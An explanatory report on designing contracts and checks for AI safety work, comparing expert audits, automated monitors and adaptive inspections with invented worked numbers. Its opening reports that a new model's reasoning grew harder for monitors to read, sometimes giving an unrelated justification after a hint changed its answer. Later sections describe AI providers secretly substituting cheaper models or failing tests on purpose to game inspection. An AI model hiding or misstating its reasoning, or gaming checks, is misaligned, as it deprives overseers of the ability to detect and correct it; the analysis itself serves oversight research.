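A monitor's error rates can also change when the model it monitors changes. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of Astra, then its newest model, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

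OpenAI had both models do tasks in which a grader could establish what had happened, such as whether a hint had changed the model's answer or whether the model had cheated on a coding problem. Another model tried to work out the same thing from the reasoning alone, from the steps and answers alone, or from all of these. Its score combined how often it detected the behaviour and how often it correctly found nothing.

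| What the monitor read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning |
| Steps and answers only | Easier to monitor |
| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths of output |

The gap arose mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning. This reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and it often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at length, but not in every test. Sometimes a hint changed Astra's answer, but its written reasoning gave an unrelated justification.

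Switching to a monitor that ignores the reasoning would not solve the problem, because monitors that read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only steps and answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same in small models that pass each token through the same layers several times. In several examples, more passes shortened the final answer and removed the explanation that would have revealed a hint's influence.

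Astra is a looped model too. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies pushing the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist is "deeply worried" by the trend, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI released Astra anyway, because in its tests the model respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor.

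A buyer whose contract depends on a reasoning monitor should therefore remeasure the monitor's error rates whenever the provider changes the model. Otherwise, if alarms fall only because the model writes down less of its reasoning, the contractor would collect a bonus even though safety had not improved.

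## When is a cheap, noisy monitor better than an expert audit?

A cheap monitor is better value than an expert audit if it saves more money than its errors add to the contractor's rent, meaning the pay the contractor receives beyond what the work costs it. This happens mainly when the safety work is cheap or the contractor can afford to pay penalties.

### Two checks of the same work

In the running example, $200,000 of safety work prevents $400,000 of expected harm. Suppose the buyer pays for the work rather than for an incident-free year. The buyer can check the work by paying an expert $60,000 to examine the contractor's records and question its staff, or by spending $5,000 on an automated monitor that scans the test logs and repair records all year. Either way, the contractor earns a bonus if it passes and nothing if it fails.

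| Illustration (invented numbers) | Expert audit | Automated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the check | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Careful contractors pass | 95% | 85% |
| Careless contractors pass | 10% | 35% |
| Smallest bonus that works | $235,300 | $400,000 |
| Contractor's rent | $23,500 | $140,000 |
| Buyer's expected payment | $283,500 | $345,000 |

The last row comes from the formula for a pass-or-fail bonus, *m* + *cp* / (*p* − *q*). The audit costs twelve times as much as the monitor, but the buyer pays about $61,500 less overall with it. The monitor saves $55,000 on the price of the check but adds about $116,500 to the rent, so the audit would be cheaper overall even if the monitor were free.

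The pass rates are for the year-end verdict, after the monitor has processed everything. The 35% of careless contractors that pass are those whose neglect the monitor can't detect, for example because they logged a repair they never made.

The contractor would prefer the monitor, which leaves it six times as much rent as the audit does. The choice of check therefore also affects how the two sides divide the gains from the work. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (2022) studies this link in general by examining which actions and payments could result from a buyer's best contract under some kind of check.

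### The break-even rule

The ratio *p* / (*p* − *q*) is the amount the buyer expects to pay in bonuses for each dollar of safety work. It is about 1.12 for the audit and 1.70 for the monitor. The monitor is the cheaper choice if

saving on the price of the check > *c* × (monitor's ratio − audit's ratio)

The saving is $55,000, which is less than the right-hand side, $200,000 times 0.58, or about $116,500. A large enough change in any one of three numbers would reverse this result.

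The monitor is cheaper if the safety work costs less than about $94,400. In the next table, we assume that the work prevents the same $400,000 of harm whatever it costs.

| Illustration (invented numbers): cost of the safety work | Expected payment with the audit | Expected payment with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $115,900 | $90,000 |
| $94,400 | $165,500 | $165,500 |
| $200,000 | $283,500 | $345,000 |
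| $300,000 | $395,300 | $515,000 |

The monitor is also cheaper if the price of the audit rises above about $121,500, or if the share of careless contractors who pass the monitor falls from 35% to below about 24%. At 20%, the buyer's expected payment falls to $266,500. Reducing false alarms alone would not make the monitor cheaper than the audit, because the buyer would still expect to pay about $312,700 even if every careful contractor passed.

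The cost of the work matters so much because a check has a fixed price, but its inaccuracy adds a percentage to the cost of the work. A buyer that wants an hour of testing before each update can tolerate a crude monitor, but a buyer that wants a year of testing by a large team probably can't.

The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe for a frontier developer costs $300,000. With the same error rates, it would be a better choice than the $5,000 monitor only if the safety work cost more than about $507,000. For a $1 million audit, that threshold would be about $1.7 million. In practice, auditing more work takes longer, so the price is not completely fixed. If the audit instead cost 30% as much as the work, as in the running example, it would be the better choice for work of any size.

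*Monitoring versus incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2001) analyses the same trade-off for a risk-neutral contractor with limited liability, and finds that the cheapest way to get more work is sometimes to offer weaker financial incentives and check much more precisely. The running example shows how this can happen. If the work costs $90,000, the buyer should use the monitor and offer a bonus of $180,000, but if it costs $100,000, the buyer should switch to the audit, with which a bonus of about $118,000 is enough.

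### Several cheap checks instead of one expensive one

The buyer could also add a second monitor. Suppose it costs another $5,000, has the same pass rates, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If contractors must pass both to earn the bonus, careful ones earn it 72% of the time and careless ones 12% of the time. The buyer's expected payment is then about $250,800, which is less than with the audit.

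Frick and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to rank checks for buyers with plenty of independent data. Their ranking doesn't depend on what the work costs or how much the contractor dislikes risk. The audit scores 2.4 and the monitor 0.64, so in the long run four independent monitor verdicts are worth slightly more than one audit and cost a third as much.

The second monitor must not miss the same problems as the first, so it would need another source of information. For example, it could repeat a few of the tests and compare the results with the contractor's log.

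### When the buyer also chooses what to pay for

So far the buyer has paid for actions. It could also pay for frequent outcomes, such as a low rate of rule violations. Software could count violations in the system's conversations, or an expert could test the deployed system. The next table assumes that the same safety work improves these outcomes and prevents the $5 million incident.

| Illustration (invented numbers): contract | Price of the check | Careful contractors pass | Careless contractors pass | Expected payment |
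|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, expert audit | $60,000 | 95% | 10% | $283,500 |
| Actions, automated monitor of records | $5,000 | 85% | 35% | $345,000 |
| Outcomes, expert test | $60,000 | 90% | 30% | $360,000 |
| Outcomes, automated violation count | $5,000 | 80% | 30% | $325,000 |

The audit of actions is still the cheapest contract. But if an expert check costs more than about $101,500, the automated violation count becomes cheaper, and the buyer changes both what it pays for and how it checks.

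A buyer that considered the two choices separately could miss this. Suppose experts charge $110,000. If the buyer pays for actions and has an expert audit them, its expected payment is about $333,500. Switching only to the monitor raises that to $345,000, and switching only to paying for outcomes raises it to $410,000. Making both changes lowers it to $325,000.

An expert lowers the rent by about $116,500 when checking actions, but by only $20,000 when checking outcomes. This difference comes from the invented pass rates, though it is plausible for real systems. When checking actions, an expert can ask an engineer why a test failed and notice a poor answer. Expertise helps less with outcomes because software can read every conversation, while an expert testing the deployed system sees only a small sample.

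The pattern could differ for a system whose violations are hard to recognise, such as subtly wrong medical advice, because an expert might then be worth more for checking outcomes. The table also leaves out the risk that a contractor reduces everyday violations but does nothing to prevent the $5 million incident.

### When the contractor has money to lose

All four contracts assume that the contractor can't lose anything. Harris and Raviv (1979) assume that it can, and prove in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that checking a risk-neutral contractor then brings no gain. The buyer can instead sell the project to the contractor, which would then bear the full $5 million loss.

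Real contractors are usually somewhere in between. As with a fine, each dollar the contractor can lose saves the buyer a dollar, until the contractor earns no rent.

| Illustration (invented numbers): most the contractor can lose | Actions, expert audit | Actions, automated monitor | Outcomes, violation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $283,500 | $345,000 | $325,000 |
| $50,000 | $260,000 | $295,000 | $275,000 |
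| $100,000 | $260,000 | $245,000 | $225,000 |
| $150,000 | $260,000 | $205,000 | $205,000 |

Once the contractor can lose more than $65,000, the violation count becomes the cheapest contract, and at $85,000 the monitor of records also becomes cheaper than the audit. When no rent is left, the buyer pays only for the work and the check, so it should buy the cheapest check that provides any information. This agrees with Demougin and Fluet, who find that a buyer should check less and use stronger incentives when the contractor can bear larger losses.

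These sums are far smaller than the $2.5 million needed to make a fine for an incident effective. Under the violation count, a $120,000 bond would eliminate the rent. If capital costs the contractor 8% a year, the bond costs $9,600 a year, so a modest deposit can be a much cheaper remedy for noise than hiring an expert.

But a deposit makes the contractor pay for the monitor's mistakes. Under the violation count, one careful contractor in five would lose $120,000 despite doing everything the buyer wanted. A large company with many such contracts could treat this as a cost of business, but a small one might refuse to sign.

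### A contractor that dislikes risk

Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, give a formula that shows how much risk aversion can matter. In their example, payments cannot be negative, and the contractor values a payment at its square root, so quadrupling the payment only doubles its value to the contractor.

Let *c* now be the sum that would just persuade this contractor to work if the buyer could see everything. In the contractor's own units, the work costs the square root of *c*. The contractor works if the square root of the bonus, multiplied by *p* − *q*, is at least that much. The smallest bonus that works is therefore *c* / (*p* − *q*)², and the buyer expects to pay

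*m* + *cp* / (*p* − *q*)²

The only change from the earlier formula is that the gap between the pass rates is squared. A check with half the gap of another therefore requires four times the bonus instead of twice.

| Illustration (invented numbers): contract | Expected payment, risk-neutral contractor | Expected payment, risk-averse contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, expert audit | $283,500 | $323,000 |
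| Actions, automated monitor of records | $345,000 | $685,000 |
| Outcomes, expert test | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| Outcomes, automated violation count | $325,000 | $645,000 |

With the risk-averse contractor, the audit of actions is the only contract that costs less than the $400,000 of harm the work prevents. A contract using the improved monitor, which 20% of careless contractors pass, would cost the buyer about $407,400. If the audit's price rose above about $137,000, the buyer would do better to forgo the safety work than to switch to automated monitoring. A contract using automated monitoring is the cheapest only if the work costs less than about $29,000.

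The calculation probably exaggerates the difference for most firms, because the contractor in it has no income besides the bonus. A developer with thousands of customers is closer to the risk-neutral column. A start-up whose survival depends on one contract may be closer to the risk-averse column, and start-ups are also the firms that can't post a bond.

### Choosing the check and the pay together

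Li and Yang mainly study a buyer that designs the check and the pay scheme together. In their example, a call centre uses software to turn recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". The employer can choose any way of sorting the recordings into ratings, but processing costs more when the ratings are more informative. The employer wants the design with the lowest total of wages and processing costs.

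The best design provably ranks the data by how strongly it suggests that the worker made an effort, then uses a few cut-off points to divide this ranking into ratings. Better ratings earn more, and the worst earns nothing. No two ratings earn the same pay, because if they did, the employer could merge them and save on processing without changing anyone's incentives.

Their square-root example, which has very noisy data, shows how many ratings are worth having. With only pass and fail ratings, the employer expects to pay 27 times what it would pay if it could see the effort. A third rating reduces this to 25 times, and no number of further ratings can bring it below 24. A buyer with poor data should therefore look for better data before designing a more elaborate bonus.

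The best pass mark in this example is so strict that only a third of hard-working employees pass, compared with 22% of the others. Frick and colleagues recommend a lenient pass mark for buyers with plentiful data. But when the data is poor and the worker can't lose money, a strict mark can make sense because fewer of those who didn't do the work get the bonus.

Other models also support simple bonuses. In Georgiadis and Szentes's *Optimal Monitoring Design* (2020), a buyer can keep buying independent signals about the work at a constant price. The buyer should stop when the evidence is strong enough in either direction, and the best contract then has only two possible payments. Harris and Raviv's best monitoring contract is also close to pass-or-fail. A worker whose effort looks acceptable is eligible for the agreed pay schedule, and otherwise receives a lower fixed sum or loses the job.

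In Li and Yang's model, a buyer who can process information more cheaply collects finer information and pays lower wages on average. Research has found that manufacturers with better information technology rate their employees on finer scales, which fits the first prediction. If the theory carries over to AI, cheaper monitors should reduce contractors' rents as well as the cost of checking.

But the theory is more useful for deciding how to use a monitor's data than for deciding whether to hire an auditor. Li and Yang take the raw data as given and warn that their assumption about costs may not suit a buyer that pays for new tests. An auditor who interviews engineers, for example, creates data that wasn't in the logs. Li and Yang suggest a two-stage model in which the buyer first pays to set up its data sources and then pays to process the data. With this model, an AI buyer could first compare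 sources, such as logs alone or logs plus an audit, and then find the best bonus for each.

Li and Yang also study workers with more than one task, such as a supermarket cashier who has to scan items accurately and be friendly to customers. In their simulation, better scanner data makes the cashier more afraid to neglect the scanning, so being rude becomes more tempting than scanning carelessly. The employer should then spend more on analysing customer feedback. For an AI buyer, software that cheaply verifies that the contractor ran its tests could likewise make it more important to check whether the contractor repaired the faults. Li and Yang chose the simulation's numbers themselves and suggest testing the prediction in a field experiment.

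If judging each worker separately costs too much, the employer should reward workers as a team or rank them against each other. A buyer with several AI suppliers could rank them by their violation counts. Ranking would also help if customers' questions changed in a way that raised false alarms for all the suppliers, since their order might stay the same.

### Whether the buyer will run the check

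An expensive check works only if the contractor believes the buyer will pay for it. Suppose the buyer owes the bonus unless the contractor fails a check, and is confident the contractor did the work. An audit would then cost the buyer $60,000 and save only 5% of the bonus, or about $11,800.

The buyer has a strong but perverse incentive to run the monitor, because it gains from the monitor's mistakes. The monitor wrongly fails 15% of careful contractors, so a $5,000 check saves the buyer an average of $60,000 in bonuses. A contractor can therefore count on the buyer to run the monitor, but has to trust the buyer to correct false alarms and pay the bonuses. For audits, hiring the auditor in advance solves the problem.

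Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, studies contracts where the contractor may skip the work and the buyer may skip the check. He compares monitoring with auditing when both are equally efficient and differ only in timing. The buyer has more information under auditing, but this makes it harder to give both sides the right incentives. Auditing therefore needs a larger difference between high and low pay, and can be the worse choice when limited liability makes such differences expensive. Because Strausz's distinction depends on when the check happens and not on who does it, an expert who checks the work while it is in progress might have some of the advantages he finds for monitoring.

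### What a real buyer does not know

For real AI systems, the prices of checks are the easiest inputs to find. The pass rates of both kinds of check are unknown, and published error rates for monitors mostly cover single harmful steps rather than a whole contract. The buyer may also be unsure what the safety work costs and how much harm it prevents.

The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the audit of actions was no longer the cheapest of the four contracts. The contractor is risk-neutral.

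| Illustration (invented numbers): input | Value in the example | Value at which another contract becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safety work | $200,000 | Below $114,000 |
| Price of an expert check | $60,000 | Above $101,500 |
| Careless contractors that pass the audit | 10% | Above 23% |
| Careful contractors that pass the audit | 95% | Below 41% |
| Careless contractors that pass the monitor of records | 35% | Below 24% |
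| Careless contractors that pass the violation count | 30% | Below 23% |
| Most the contractor can lose | $0 | Above $65,000 |

Careless contractors that pass again matter much more than careful ones that fail. The choice between a monitor and an audit also depends on what the contractor can lose. A buyer can check this before signing by reading the liability clause and the contractor's accounts, so it is a sensible place to start.

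Measuring the pass rates is much harder. If a buyer tried the monitor on 20 contractors known to be careless and 7 passed, the true rate could be between about 15% and 59%, which would put the buyer's expected payment between about $249,000 and $664,000. The monitor is better than the audit at the low end of that range, but at the high end it costs far more than the harm it helps to prevent. If 35% still passed in a larger test, the buyer would need to test roughly 75 careless contractors to be reasonably sure that the true rate was above the break-even point of 24%.

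A buyer that is unsure of the pass rates can offer a larger bonus, so that the contractor still has a reason to work if the check is worse than expected. If the buyer allows for careless contractors passing 10 percentage points more often, the expected payment under the audit rises by about $30,000, to $313,300. It rises by $85,000 with the monitor of records and by $80,000 with the violation count, and both of those contracts then cost more than the $400,000 of harm that the work prevents. The same error raises the payment more under a noisy check because the gap between the pass rates of careful and careless contractors is already small.

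But a buyer is likely to be less sure of the audit's error rates than of the monitor's, because testing auditors is expensive. Confirming that fewer than 23% of careless contractors pass would take more than 40 audits if the true rate is 10%. At $60,000 each, those audits would cost about $2.5 million, far more than any single buyer in this example could justify. The buyer can test monitoring software repeatedly on the same old records for very little money.

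## Should the buyer combine the two, and which cases should the expert see?

A buyer can often pay less by using both checks than either alone, provided that the monitor and the expert don't miss the same problems. The expert should examine contractors that the monitor has passed, before the buyer pays their bonus. Many buyers would probably send the expert to investigate alarms instead. That can also be worthwhile, mainly because it stops harm, but it does little to make the contractor do the work.

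### Auditing the contractors that pass

Suppose the buyer in the running example runs the $5,000 monitor first, orders the $60,000 audit only if the contractor passes, and pays the bonus only if the contractor passes both. Each check has the same pass rates as before. If their errors are independent, a careful contractor earns the bonus 80.75% of the time (0.85 × 0.95) and a careless one 3.5% (0.35 × 0.10).

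| Illustration (invented numbers) | Careful contractors that earn the bonus | Careless contractors that earn the bonus | Expected cost of checks | Buyer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 85% | 35% | $5,000 | $345,000 |
| Audit alone | 95% | 10% | $60,000 | $283,500 |
| Both checks for every contractor | 80.75% | 3.5% | $65,000 | $274,100 |
| Audit only if the monitor passes the contractor | 80.75% | 3.5% | $56,000 | $265,100 |
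| Audit only if the monitor flags the contractor | 99.25% | 41.5% | $14,000 | $357,700 |

Auditing only the contractors that pass the monitor costs about $18,500 less than using the audit alone. The monitor adds $5,000, but it makes 15% of the audits unnecessary, which saves $9,000. It also cuts the contractor's rent by about $14,500, because few careless contractors get past both checks.

Using the monitor alone would be cheaper than adding the expert if the safety work cost less than about $78,000, the audit cost more than about $154,000, or the contractor could lose more than about $89,000.

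A second monitor whose errors were independent of the first's would be cheaper still, at $250,800 in total. But two programs that read the same logs probably make more of the same mistakes than a program and a person do. If the second monitor passed 45% of the careless contractors that the first had passed, instead of 35%, the expert would be the better second check.

### Why a flagged contractor needs no audit

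In the last row of the table, the expert examines only the contractors that the monitor flagged. The buyer pays those that the expert clears and all those that passed the monitor. This costs more than using the monitor alone.

The problem with this contract is that careless contractors that fool the monitor collect the bonus without an expert audit. The expert also wrongly clears 10% of the careless contractors that the monitor catches. If a buyer initially thinks careful and careless contractors are equally common, they should put the chance that a contractor is careless at 31% after a flag and a clean audit, and at 29% after a pass from the monitor and no audit. So the contract pays flagged contractors on slightly weaker evidence of care than it pays the others.

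If the buyer doesn't pay flagged contractors at all, auditing them cannot affect how they behave. They get nothing whatever the expert finds.

### Adaptive contracts

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies such two-step checks in general. In an adaptive contract, the buyer decides whether to order the second check after seeing the result of the first. The buyer in the paper gives writing or coding tasks to an AI provider, which may secretly use a cheaper model than the buyer wants.

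The provider first chooses a model. The buyer then sees a free but crude signal, such as the length of an answer. The contract states in advance, for each possible signal, whether the buyer will pay for an inspection, what the provider earns without one, and what it earns after each inspection result. No payment can be negative. The best contract makes the desired model the provider's most profitable choice at the lowest expected total of payments and inspection costs.

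In an earlier paper, *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) proposed paying providers based on only one check, an automatic grade for each answer. The lowest expected payment depends on the ratio of false passes to true passes, as in the pass-or-fail formula, even if the buyer knows only an upper limit on the provider's costs. They calculated contracts for three sizes of the Code Llama model on two sets of programming problems. The contract for the easier set was more expensive because the largest model's lead over the others was smaller there. Not knowing the provider's exact costs raised the payment by about 15%.

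A buyer who uses inspections can end up with nothing even when the work is worth doing. In one of Saig and colleagues' examples, good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the provider 1. The free signal is the same whether or not the provider does good work, so to get good work the buyer must pay 1 for an inspection that reveals the truth and 1 to the provider, leaving nothing. A buyer who could observe the value of the work for free would always keep something by offering the provider a fixed share.

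Finding the best adaptive contract is easy in two situations. One is when the provider has few possible actions. With only two, such as doing the safety work or skipping it, the buyer needs to inspect after at most one of the possible signals, so a computer can try each signal in turn and work out the best payments for it.

The other is when the two checks are independent and better models tend to score higher on both. The best contract then pays for at most one signal that the buyer doesn't inspect and at most one inspection result. The combined check in the running example has this simple form, since the buyer pays only for a clean audit after a pass from the monitor.

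Without such structure, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Finding a contract even a hundredth as good as the best one is also NP-hard. The proof describes a provider with many possible shortcuts, each of which is exposed only if the buyer inspects after one of two particular signals. The buyer has to find the smallest set of inspections that would expose every shortcut, a problem long known to be intractable. A buyer with dozens of warning signals and an inventive provider would therefore do well to group the signals into a few categories.

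Saig and colleagues name Dye's *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (1986) as one of the closest earlier models. Dye also found a very simple rule for when to inspect, but he assumed, among other things, that the contractor dislikes risk. Saig and colleagues also distinguish their inspections, which measure the result more accurately, from those in a 2026 paper by Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, which reveal the contractor's action. The calculations in the running example apply to either kind of inspection because they depend only on the pass rates and prices.

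### Two experiments

Saig and colleagues calculated the best contracts for two sets of real test data. In the first, a user wants good answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a public test of language models. The provider can use one of three older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The user can check for free whether an answer is at least 250 characters long. For 30 cents, a person compares the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the user gains $2 if the provider's answer is better.

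Under the best contract, a human compares only the short answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The contract pays 47 cents for a short answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo's and 3 cents for any long answer. The provider then prefers to use GPT-4o, and the user gains an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive option. The non-adaptive options were a flat price, payment by length alone, a human comparison of every answer, and both checks on every answer.

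The gain comes from inspecting only the short answers. These make up 11% of GPT-4o's answers, so inspections cost an average of about 3 cents per answer instead of 30. If the user inspected every answer, GPT-4o's average value of $1.08 would fall below 78 cents, and the user would do better with GPT-4o mini, which is worth 88 cents. The provider also benefits from the adaptive contract, earning about 5 cents per answer for running a model that costs it half a cent.

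The adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90 of 100 random resamplings of the prompts. It was also still better when the cost of inspections was divided or multiplied by five. But a provider that learned the rule could pad its short answers to avoid inspection, a risk Saig and colleagues acknowledge for any contract that relies on length.

The second experiment uses SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. The buyer wants GPT-5, which succeeds 65% of the time. The provider is mainly tempted to use GPT-5 mini instead, which succeeds 59.8% of the time and costs about an eighth as much to run. The buyer starts with two tests and can then order eight more. Saig and colleagues simulated the results from each model's average success rate, so the tests are independent by construction.

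The best rule depends on the price of a test. If tests are cheap, the buyer should order the extra eight tests when the provider passes both of the first two. If tests are more expensive, the buyer should order the extra eight when the provider fails both, and if they are very expensive, the buyer should never order them. When each test cost 125, a little less than the 140 that GPT-5 costs to run, the cheapest design had 3 initial tests and 17 follow-up tests.

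With the success rates and costs in the paper, the best contract under the middle rule pays only a provider that fails both initial tests and then passes all eight others. The extra tests are therefore the only way to get paid, rather than a second chance for an unlucky provider. GPT-5 would earn the reward about 0.4% of the time, and the reward would have to be nearly 700 times what the model costs to run. The contract is cheap because GPT-5 fails both initial tests only 12% of the time, so the buyer seldom pays for the extra ones. But it would also give the provider a strong reason to fail the first two tests on purpose. No sensible buyer would sign such a contract, so this result is not a good argument for sending experts to flagged contractors.

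### Mistakes that the monitor and the expert share

The $265,100 total depends on the expert wrongly passing 10% of the careless contractors that the monitor missed, the same rate as for careless contractors in general. But the expert may miss them for the same reason the monitor did. If a contractor logs a repair it never made, and both the monitor and the expert rely on that log, neither will detect the missing repair.

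If the expert passes 20% of the careless contractors that fooled the monitor, the buyer's expected payment rises to about $275,000. If that rate is above about 28%, the combination costs more than the audit alone. When the expert passes only 10% of careless contractors overall, the rate can be at most 28.6%, which it reaches if every careless contractor that fools the expert has also fooled the monitor. The combination then costs only about $700 more than the audit alone.

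A buyer who wrongly assumes the errors are independent can lose much more. It will offer a bonus of about $258,900, the smallest that would make the work worthwhile for the contractor if the errors were independent. If the expert passes 20% of the contractors that fooled the monitor, doing the work adds only about $191,000 to the contractor's expected bonus. The contractor then saves money by skipping the $200,000 of work, and the buyer bears an extra $400,000 of expected harm.

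To guard against complete overlap, the buyer would have to raise the bonus to about $282,700, which eliminates the advantage over the audit alone. So the combination saves money only for a buyer with good reason to think that the errors are mostly separate. Measuring the overlap directly would take dozens of audits of contractors that are known to be careless but have passed the monitor's check.

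Saig and colleagues found the same pattern when they added correlation between the tests in their coding experiment. Under the best contract, the buyer still inspected after at most one signal, but the contract became more expensive as the correlation grew because the extra tests gave the buyer less information.

Keeping the monitor's and the expert's errors separate is probably easier than measuring how much they overlap. If the monitor reads the repair log, the expert should rerun some of the tests or question the engineers who made the repairs. Hiding the monitor's verdict from the expert may also help, since an auditor who knows a contractor has already passed one check might look less carefully. The buyer could have the expert audit a few contractors that the monitor flagged, so that the order for an audit doesn't reveal the verdict.

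### Reasons to investigate flags anyway

If a contract works perfectly, every contractor does the safety work and every flag is a false alarm. But buyers can't be sure their contracts work, and a flag during the year may come early enough to prevent harm.

Suppose the monitor produces its result halfway through the year, with the same error rates as before. Over the remaining six months, a careless contractor's system is expected to cause $200,000 more harm than a careful one's. If an audit confirms the neglect, the buyer can avoid that extra harm by switching the system off or insisting on repairs. For simplicity, we assume that either step costs the buyer nothing.

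The audit costs $60,000 and catches 90% of careless contractors, so it is worth ordering for a flagged contractor if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the contractor is careless. The monitor flags 65% of careless contractors and 15% of careful ones. The buyer should therefore audit a flagged contractor if it believed before the flag that at least about one in ten contractors is careless. Each flag here applies to a whole contractor. A monitor can also raise thousands of alarms about single steps, which is far more than an expert could review for $60,000.

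Investigating flags also corrects false alarms. Under the contract that pays a bonus only for two passes, a careful contractor misses the bonus in 19% of years, and a risk-averse contractor will want extra pay for that risk.

For the risk-averse contractor that values a payment at its square root, auditing only after a pass from the monitor costs the buyer about $326,600, while the audit alone costs $323,000. The cheapest option, at about $321,000, is to run both checks on every contractor and pay about $300,000 for passing both and $97,000 for a clean audit after the monitor flags the contractor. The differences are small, but a partial payment to cleared contractors can save the buyer more than the extra audits cost.

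### Ever rarer audits with ever larger rewards

The buyer could also save money by auditing at random. Suppose it has no monitor and audits with a fixed probability that it announces in advance. In theory, it can then cut the cost of audits to almost nothing by paying only contractors that pass an audit and raising the bonus as audits become rarer. The contractor's average earnings stay the same, so it has the same reason to do the work.

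| Illustration (invented numbers): chance of an audit | Bonus for passing, if the buyer pays only audited contractors | Buyer's expected payment | Buyer's expected payment if unaudited contractors earn the bonus too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $235,300 | $283,500 | $283,500 |
| 50% | $470,600 | $253,500 | $488,800 |
| 10% | $2.35 million | $229,500 | $2.35 million |
| 1% | $23.5 million | $224,100 | $23.5 million |

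In the third column, the expected payment falls towards $223,500, which is what the buyer would pay if audits were free. It never reaches that figure, so whatever audit rate the buyer chooses, a lower one would be cheaper. Saig and colleagues prove this for adaptive contracts in general and call the resulting contracts impractical. At an audit rate of 1%, a careful contractor would do $200,000 of work for a less than 1 in 100 chance of receiving $23.5 million. Few buyers could afford that payment, and any contractor that dislikes risk would refuse the contract.

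They consider two restrictions, either of which removes the result. One caps the reward, so that a contractor never earns more after an audit than without one. This suits safety audits, where the buyer is usually looking for reasons to pay less. But careless contractors that escape an audit now collect the bonus, as in the last column. When audits are rarer, more careless contractors escape, so the bonus has to be larger, and the buyer pays it to nearly everyone. In the running example, the buyer should audit every time.

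Random audits become more attractive if the contractor has something to lose. If the contractor could lose about $229,000 or more, auditing half the time would be cheaper than auditing every time.

The other restriction is that the buyer can't commit to an audit rate. A contract can state a rate of 1%, but the contractor may have no way to check that the buyer draws lots. If the buyer owes $23.5 million only when it audits, it will avoid auditing. The contractor expects this and skips the work. An uncommitted buyer will audit some of the time, rather than always or never, only if auditing and not auditing cost it the same, so the payment without an audit must equal the price of the audit plus the average payment after one. This rules out huge prizes for audited contractors, and in the running example it again makes auditing every time the cheapest choice.

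Random audits can still help under these restrictions, but perhaps not by much. Saig and colleagues constructed a case with three possible actions in which the best fixed inspection rule costs 6.6. With the cap on rewards, inspecting 62.5% of the time after one of the signals lowers the cost to 6.375. Without commitment, inspecting 52.5% of the time lowers it to 6.315. These savings are 3% to 4%, but nobody has yet worked out how large they can be in general.

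### Few inspectors and many contractors

A large buyer such as a government may have more contractors than its inspectors can visit. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2024) study how the buyer should divide its inspectors' time. In their model, each contractor decides how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. Skipping the step sometimes causes a disaster, and an inspection always reveals whether the contractor took the step. A contractor earns nothing after a disaster or after being caught skipping the step.

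Let *c* be the cost of the safety step, *h* the chance that neglect causes a disaster, and *i* the chance of an inspection. A contractor that skips the step gets paid only if it escapes both. To make the step worthwhile, its expected pay must therefore be at least

*c* / (1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *i*))

If the safety step costs $200,000 and neglect causes a disaster 10% of the time, the contractor will take the step only if it expects to be paid at least $2 million without inspections, or about $364,000 if the buyer inspects half the time. The contractor's pay in this model is a share of what the project earns, so if the project earns less than $2 million, no share is large enough to get the contractor to take the step without inspections. The model also has no vanishing audits, because a contractor that passes an inspection earns the same as one that the buyer didn't inspect.

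When inspections become more expensive, the buyer should inspect less and pay the contractor more. When the safety step itself becomes more expensive, the buyer should pay at least as much as before, but the best inspection rate can rise or fall. The contractor is more tempted to skip a costlier step, but higher pay gives it more to lose if an inspector catches it doing so. A regulator that responds to expensive safety rules just by ordering more inspections may therefore be wasting money.

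When inspectors are limited, inspecting all contractors equally can be a mistake, even if the contractors are all alike. In one of Fallah and Jordan's examples, raising a contractor's inspection rate by 5 percentage points brings the buyer's gain from that contractor to less than 1.3, while raising it by 10 points brings the gain to more than 3. A buyer with 10 points to divide between two identical contractors should therefore give them all to one.

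The buyer should also focus inspections on contractors that are cheap to inspect. Suppose half of the contractors cost more to inspect but are otherwise identical to the rest, and higher pay alone could persuade any of them to take the safety step. If there are enough contractors for each inspector, the buyer should never inspect the half that cost more to inspect. Each contractor can have only a small chance of an inspection, and at such low rates an inspection reduces the necessary pay by about the same amount for everyone. The buyer therefore gains more by inspecting the cheaper half, and has to rely on higher pay for the others.

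This rewards contractors for being hard to inspect. An AI company with scattered records and a complicated system would face fewer expert audits and earn more than a well-organised competitor. A buyer can reduce the problem by specifying, before it signs, what records and access the contractor must provide, or by making the contractor pay for any audit that costs more than an agreed sum.

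## What if the contractor games the check, or the auditor has other interests?

The pass rates of audits and monitors, which we have so far treated as fixed, in practice also depend on the contract. A contractor with a large bonus at stake will look for ways to pass without doing the work, and an auditor that owes its job to the contractor may let it. Both raise *q*, the share of careless contractors that pass, which increases the contractor's rent.

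### Work that the buyer cannot measure

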